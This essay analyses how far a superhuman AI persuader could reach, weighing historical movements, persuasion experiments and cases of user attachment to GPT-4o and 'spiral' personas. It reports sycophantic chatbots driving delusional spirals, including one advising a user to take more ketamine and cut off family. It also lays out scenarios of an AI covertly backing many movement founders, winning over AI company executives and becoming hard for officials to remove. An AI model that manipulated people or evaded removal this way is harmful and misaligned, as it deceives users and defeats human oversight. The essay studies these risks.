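Personal ties could make the measured effects too small as well as too large. Someone convinced by a chatbot may then convince a sister or a colleague, but the researchers surveyed only the people who had talked to the chatbot. Disputed estimates of hate radio's effect on militia violence in Rwanda put the spillovers into neighbouring villages at nearly three times the direct effect. To detect similar spillovers from AI, researchers would have to randomly assign whole towns or workplaces to a chatbot's influence, then survey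 the people there who had never talked to it.

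## How far a superhuman persuader could reach

In short typed conversations, AI systems already persuade strangers better than champion debaters do. It is much less clear whether an AI system could win followers on the scale of a religion, or talk people into acts that ruin them. People who argue about this are often thinking of different acts and different time spans.

### Are humans near the limit?

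Mowshowitz thinks humans are nowhere near the limit of persuasion, and that a machine that read its listeners well and rehearsed every conversation would easily outdo them. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gave a reason to doubt this. Evolution has long favoured people who could persuade others, so humans are probably closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics. But evolution worked mostly on persuasion within small groups whose members knew one another, and it improved listeners' defences along with speakers' skills. It did not select for the best ways of persuading strangers by text.

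The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that words can produce extreme acts. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. He is surely right, but we can infer little from this about a persuader who has months. A ten-word limit would handicap any persuader, just as a chess program far better than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it starts with half its pieces.

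Caplan himself gave examples of words having large effects over longer periods. He thought a psychologically normal person could hardly follow a very biased news source for long without absorbing its outlook. He also estimated, from polls of his Twitter followers, that his book *Selfish Reasons to Have More Kids* had led to the birth of hundreds of children, perhaps over a thousand. Few decisions are as demanding or lasting as having a child. But his interviewer, Rob Wiblin, whose wife was pregnant, put the chance that the book had made the difference at only 10 to 20%, and said the decision had been a close call anyway. The book probably had its largest effects on people like Wiblin, who were already close to deciding to have a child.

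In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the more testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. The donation experiment counts somewhat against them, since giving costs the donor money and Claude raised far more than the professional canvassers did. But the sums were tiny, and people who give to a children's charity are usually glad they did. Nobody has compared AI with skilled humans at getting people to hand over their savings or leave their families, and no ethics committee would allow such an experiment.

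The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. If listeners were easy to fool, speakers would exploit them until listening was no longer worth the trouble. Humans therefore evolved to check what they hear against what they already believe, and to consider who is speaking and why. Mercier accepts that people hold many false beliefs, but thinks that most of these fit their existing views and rarely affect what they do. In 2016, for example, many Americans believed a rumour that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding a child-abuse ring. Most did nothing about it, though some left bad reviews online and one went there with a rifle.

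The mixed results of Nazi and Soviet propaganda mostly support Mercier's theory. But the theory also allows for AI to be persuasive, because people who weigh reasons should respond to a system that gives them a great many, which is roughly how AI beat the debaters. People may be easier to mislead when they have to judge the speaker, since listeners to both the debaters and the AI were poor at telling who was making false claims.

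On AI forums, "superpersuasion" can mean anything from outdoing a good car salesman to controlling a listener's limbs with sounds. Nothing suggests that the strongest version is possible, because a persuader would need detailed knowledge of the listener's brain, and a conversation provides very little. A more plausible version is a system that talks to millions of people individually and is about as compelling as the great demagogues. Sceptics doubt that the individual conversations would add much, since advertisers and parties already divide their audiences into groups, and a hundred or so profiles may capture most of what matters about a listener. The experiments support the sceptics so far, because personal information made persuasion only slightly more effective.

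### Which limits an AI loosens

| Historical limit | Evidence from past movements | What an AI could change | Strength of the evidence about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message quality | Hitler's speeches barely moved the vote in the counties he visited | A clear gain: about 1.6 times the effect of elite debaters | Strong for opinions just after a conversation, weak for costly acts |
| Exposure | Free access turned under 2% of Beijing students into regular readers of foreign news | Potentially a very large gain where people already use a chatbot daily | Weak: eight weeks of covert hints moved opinion by one point |
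| Predisposition | Broadcasts mostly moved people in a direction they already favoured | Some gain: after talking to an AI, 48% of a policy's opponents supported it | Moderate, but only for low-stakes issues and short periods |
| Personal ties | About ten times as many Mormon investigators were baptised when members had introduced them | Attachment to the AI itself, but not a sister's or colleague's example | Case studies of people who selected themselves |
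| Retention | Most recruits to the Unification Church left within two years | Cheap daily contact | Weak: most of the effect of one conversation fades within months |
| Timing | The Nazi vote multiplied during the Depression | Better knowledge of hidden discontent | No direct test |
| Organisation | Nazi branches kept the party alive until the Depression | Cheap clerical work, training and coordination | No direct test for movements |
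| Force | Rulers suppressed or imposed whole religions | Little, unless the AI persuades the people who command it | No direct test |

AI has the clearest advantage in message quality, but message quality rarely seems to have been what limited large movements. Exposure limited them more often, and the evidence that AI increases exposure is much weaker.

AI could help a persuader work with people's predispositions because a chatbot, unlike a radio station, can give each listener the argument they are most likely to accept. This works better for winning votes than for spreading a religion. Believers meet and compare what they have heard, and a religion that had promised each of them something different might not survive that. Political parties can survive more inconsistency. The Nazis, for example, made incompatible promises to different groups.

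*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could try to persuade children if adults proved too difficult. Evidence from Germans born in the 1930s and from the East German coming-of-age ceremony makes this the best-supported route to lasting change. However, the Nazi and East German governments ran the schools, and today's parents and teachers could object to what a chatbot was telling children.

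Patience may be an AI's most useful trait for keeping followers. Every night, a chatbot could give millions of people the kind of attention that wavering followers of the Unification Church got from other believers. We can't tell from the follow-up experiments how long persuasion would last with that much reinforcement. But a user can leave a chatbot by closing a window, which is far easier than leaving a house full of friends.

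*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* accepts that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, but its main argument is that an AI can also wait for the right moment. It could support many ambitious people at once and then concentrate on those who were making progress. Nobody can predict which of many equally able founders will be lucky, but a persuader who had backed them all could benefit from that luck without any unusual skill. The plan assumes that the founders' chances are fairly independent and that nobody notices their common backer. It would also fail if every founder needed a crisis that never came.

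An AI that people confide in could also learn what they hide from their neighbours, which neither the Shah nor Khomeini knew.

Organisation takes labour, some of which software can supply cheaply. Wiblin made this point to Caplan in general terms, saying that a human takes 15 or 20 years to become useful, while anyone with enough computers can copy a program at once. Jehovah's Witnesses spend about 6,650 hours preaching for each baptism. If a quarter-hour conversation with a chatbot cost five cents to run, the same number of hours would cost about $1,300. This comparison overstates the saving, because many of the Witnesses' hours go on people who don't want to listen, and a chatbot would have to find willing listeners too.

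Running a movement also involves getting members to trust one another. A commenter on the LessWrong post speculated that five fairly able people with different skills would be formidable if they coordinated through an AI they all trusted. If so, an AI could make a small group more effective without recruiting anyone new.

### Three illustrations

The chain of factors makes it easier to see how much each improvement could matter. Suppose that a demanding movement campaigns in a country of 100 million adults. Its message reaches 2% of them, 5% of those accept it, 10% of the people who accept it join, and 20% of those who join are still members five years later:

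$$100{,}000{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 = 2{,}000$$

These figures are invented, but some of the changes below use ratios from the experiments.

In Illustration 1, acceptance triples and exposure stays fixed. An AI writes the movement's messages and talks to everyone who responds, so 15% of those who hear the message accept it instead of 5%. Lasting membership rises from 2,000 to 6,000. Even if everyone who heard the message accepted it, membership would reach only 40,000, because 98% of the country never hears it.

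Membership would triple if the extra 200,000 people who accept were as likely to join and stay as the original 100,000. They probably aren't, since the ordinary campaign failed to convince them. If they are half as likely to join and half as likely to stay, they add 1,000 members, for a total of 3,000.

*Illustration 2. Exposure grows because people already consult the system.* Half of all adults use the chatbot every day, and it mentions the movement to three-fifths of those users, so exposure rises from 2% to 30%. If acceptance stays at 5%, the movement ends up with 30,000 lasting members, fifteen times the original number.

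But people who opened the chatbot to ask about a recipe are less receptive than people who answered a campaign's invitation. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, covert arguments had only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation, even among users who received them. If acceptance falls in the same proportion, from 5% to 1%, membership reaches only 6,000. The company could have the chatbot argue openly instead, which might keep acceptance higher but would give users a good reason to switch to a rival. The movement's size therefore depends mainly on the acceptance rate among people who never asked to hear about it.

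*Illustration 3: recruits bring in others.* Let *R* be the number of further lasting members whom each lasting member brings in, on average. The original 2,000 bring in 2,000 × *R*, who bring in 2,000 × *R*², and so on. As long as *R* is below 1, the total is

$$2{,}000 \times (1 + R + R^2 + \dots) = \frac{2{,}000}{1-R}$$

With *R* at 0.3, the movement ends up with about 2,900 members. Suppose an AI runs the campaign and also coaches the members, and acceptance triples among both the people the campaign reaches and the members' friends. The campaign then brings in 6,000 members, *R* rises to 0.9, and the total reaches 60,000, about 21 times what it was. If acceptance triples only among the people the AI talks to directly, *R* stays at 0.3 and the total is about 8,600.

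This is the best case for a superhuman persuader, because a moderate advantage can have a huge effect when *R* is close to 1. But nearly all of the gain depends on the AI passing its advantage on to the members, and some of that advantage might not transfer. In the debating experiments, at least four hours of coaching from the AI barely improved skilled humans. Members also run out of receptive friends as a movement grows, which lowers *R* again.

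If *R* is above 1, the sum has no limit, and the movement grows until it runs short of receptive people. In the model of recruitment and departure, *R* is *c* divided by *d* while the movement is small. The Jehovah's Witnesses' figures for 2019 imply an *R* of about 1.6, counting members' own children. They grew by only 1.3% that year because the average member takes decades to bring in 1.6 people. A movement's growth rate therefore depends on both *R* and how long each round of recruitment takes. An AI that shortened a round from years to weeks could make a movement spread much faster without making anyone more persuasive.

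### Can a chatbot be the friend?

If people form ties with an AI, it may not need their friends' influence to persuade them. The largest documented case of such ties involves GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and made the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but brought it back after users protested. OpenAI permanently retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

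Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 #keep4o posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. The posts had about 58 million views. Of those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. Others complained about users' rights or the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 2% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about finding an alternative.

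Many of these people were defending a useful tool rather than a companion they were attached to. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found signs of relational attachment in 402 of 1,482 posts, or 27%. Wu's figure would be about 15% as a share of all classifiable posts, including those that gave no reason. Wu also classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the disputed model, so the percentages may be imprecise.

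The table gives the sizes of this and other groups.

| Group | Known size | What membership involved |
|---|---|---|
| People still choosing GPT-4o each day in January 2026 | 0.1% of ChatGPT users, perhaps 100,000 to 800,000 people | Selecting an older model |
| #keep4o campaign | 6,270 accounts | Posting about ten times each, on average |
| r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum about AI partners | Over 27,000 members in 2025 | Joining an online forum |
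| Users of "spiral" personas | 115 confirmed cases, and a guess of 2,000 to 10,000 in all | Often posting the AI's writings and building communities around them |
| Delusional spirals | Almost 300 documented cases | Holding outlandish beliefs with great confidence |

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* reports that 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, but a base of 800 million would give 800,000. The percentage understates demand because only paying subscribers could choose the model by then. Even so, nearly everyone who had used GPT-4o as the default moved on.

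Joining a forum about AI partners doesn't prove attachment either. The 27,000 members reported in *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) may include curious onlookers. In *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) examined 5,504 posts from eight AI companion communities. Although the search terms favoured posts about relationships and attachment, only 45% of the posts were about the user's own relationship with a bot.

Some users' bonds with GPT-4o were strong enough to make them campaign for it, and the campaign kept the model available for about six more months. But these users were defending the bond itself. Nobody knows how many of them would have joined a party or changed religion because the model suggested it.

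The "spiral" personas come closer to a movement. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes chatbot characters that present themselves as awakened beings and talk constantly about spirals and recursion. Users who took to them posted long manifestos, set up forums and campaigned for AI rights. Some spread short texts that helped bring out similar characters in other people's chatbots. Lopez thought most of these users were not the kind of people who would have started such a project before this.

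But Lopez estimates that they make up between one in 80,000 and one in 400,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users. Lopez found them by reading Reddit accounts, which would miss people who kept quiet. The strongest predictors were heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. These look like predispositions, although Lopez also found successful software developers and people who had mocked AI enthusiasts among them.

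The timing suggests that users did not do most of the recruiting. Cases were rare until the start of April 2025, then rose sharply, and Lopez thinks the main cause was an update to GPT-4o on 27 March. A movement that spread from user to user would more likely have grown gradually. If most people met the persona directly in their own chatbot, *R* was probably low. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post that compares the personas with biological parasites, notes that the affected population may be too sparse for the personas to adapt quickly. It also describes a problem that religions don't usually face. Companies retire or replace the models the personas depend on within months, so whole lines of personas may die out.

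Delusional spirals are rarer but show how deeply a chatbot can affect one person. Caplan may be right about ten words, but some people have done extreme things after reading thousands. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) recounts the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 such cases, and reports have linked serious ones to at least 14 deaths.

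These cases fall short of deliberate persuasion, because a sycophantic chatbot tells users what they want to hear and so tends to take them further in whatever direction they were already going. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. All the participants had expressed affection for the chatbot or romantic interest in it, but they had not all adopted a creed that someone had chosen in advance. A persuader with a particular cause would need to win the same trust while sometimes disagreeing with the user, and nobody has shown how much of the bond would survive the disagreement.

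Chatbots also have trouble giving someone fellow believers, because one chatbot is a single source no matter how often it repeats itself. Many coordinated AI personas could look like a crowd, but they can't hide a fugitive or face the police beside a marcher. If users learned that one operator controlled all the personas, they might also count them as a single source. The #keep4o users and the spiral enthusiasts found company by meeting other people online who felt the same way.

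The people an AI can most easily attract may not be those a movement most needs. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* had the impression that most people in love with a chatbot were older and about four-fifths were women, while the young engineers who could help an AI most seemed resistant. Even if that is accurate, a system with a different manner might attract a different group.

### Rivals and distrust

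*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* began as a reply to a friend who thought society would adapt. People notice when somebody is manipulating them and change their behaviour, whereas a software flaw works the same way every time until someone fixes it. People also compete for influence, so anyone who gains a new advantage soon faces opponents with the same one.

Opposing AIs could cancel out much of each other's influence. Suppose one side's AI moves listeners 13 points towards a policy and the other side's moves them 11 points away. If the effects simply subtract, people who hear both end up 2 points closer to the policy. The more persuasive AI still has an advantage, but its size depends on that AI's lead over the other, which may be much smaller than its lead over humans. However, someone who uses a single chatbot for news, advice and company may never encounter the other side's AI.

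Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasion could help small charities, grassroots campaigns and public defenders against richer opponents, or could concentrate influence among the already powerful. In *Import AI 462*, Clark describes a similar dilemma for regulation, in which leaving persuasive AI to the market would make advertising far more effective, while reserving it for governments could help authoritarian ones stay in power. The second danger has the clearer historical precedent, in Germany's government-controlled radio.

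Distrust would limit a superhuman persuader's reach even if it had no rival. People already find it less acceptable for a campaign to use a chatbot than a human, and a scandal about secret persuasion could make them wary of everything a chatbot says about politics. That wariness might not protect them for long. Most people distrust advertising and still buy advertised products, and a chatbot that gives good medical and legal advice for years will earn trust that a salesman could not. Distrust also does more to protect people from an AI they can identify than from a human who repeats its arguments.

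### Persuading a few people

A persuader may not need to persuade many people if a few can act on everyone else's behalf, as Hindenburg and Constantine did. The Nazis and the Christians first had to become numerous enough for a ruler to take them seriously, but an AI might skip that stage if rulers already consult it.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names the heads of AI companies as the most obvious targets. They talk to AI systems constantly, want to believe that AI will turn out well, and are probably biased in favour of something they helped to create. Their companies' models write software for much of the world and talk to enormous numbers of people, so winning over one executive could give a persuasive AI the reach it lacks. But the post gives no evidence that executives are unusually easy to persuade, and they have colleagues, boards and engineers who might object.

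Some simple arithmetic shows why the number of people who must agree matters so much. Suppose that an AI has a 2% chance of persuading any given official to take some drastic step. If any one of 50 officials could take it alone, the AI has a 64% chance of finding one who will:

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

If the step requires three particular officials to agree, the chance is 0.02³, or eight in a million. Both figures assume that the officials decide independently. In practice, the first official to agree might win over or alarm the others.

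Officials also have some experience with persuasive experts. Generals, economists and scientists have long known more than the politicians they advise, and many have exaggerated the importance of their own fields. These advisers have had a lot of influence, but politicians have often ignored them or played them off against one another. An AI adviser may be in the same position, at least while officials can get a second opinion from someone who doesn't rely on the same system.

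Grigori Rasputin, a Siberian peasant and faith healer, had almost no popular following when he became one of the most influential people in Russia. His influence depended largely on the tsar and his wife, who believed that he could relieve their son's haemophilia. Few other parents that powerful needed him as much. The rest of the court grew alarmed at his influence, and one night in December 1916 a group of nobles murdered him. An AI adviser could be harder to remove, because it could be running on thousands of computers and the officials who wanted to remove it might be relying on it for their own work.
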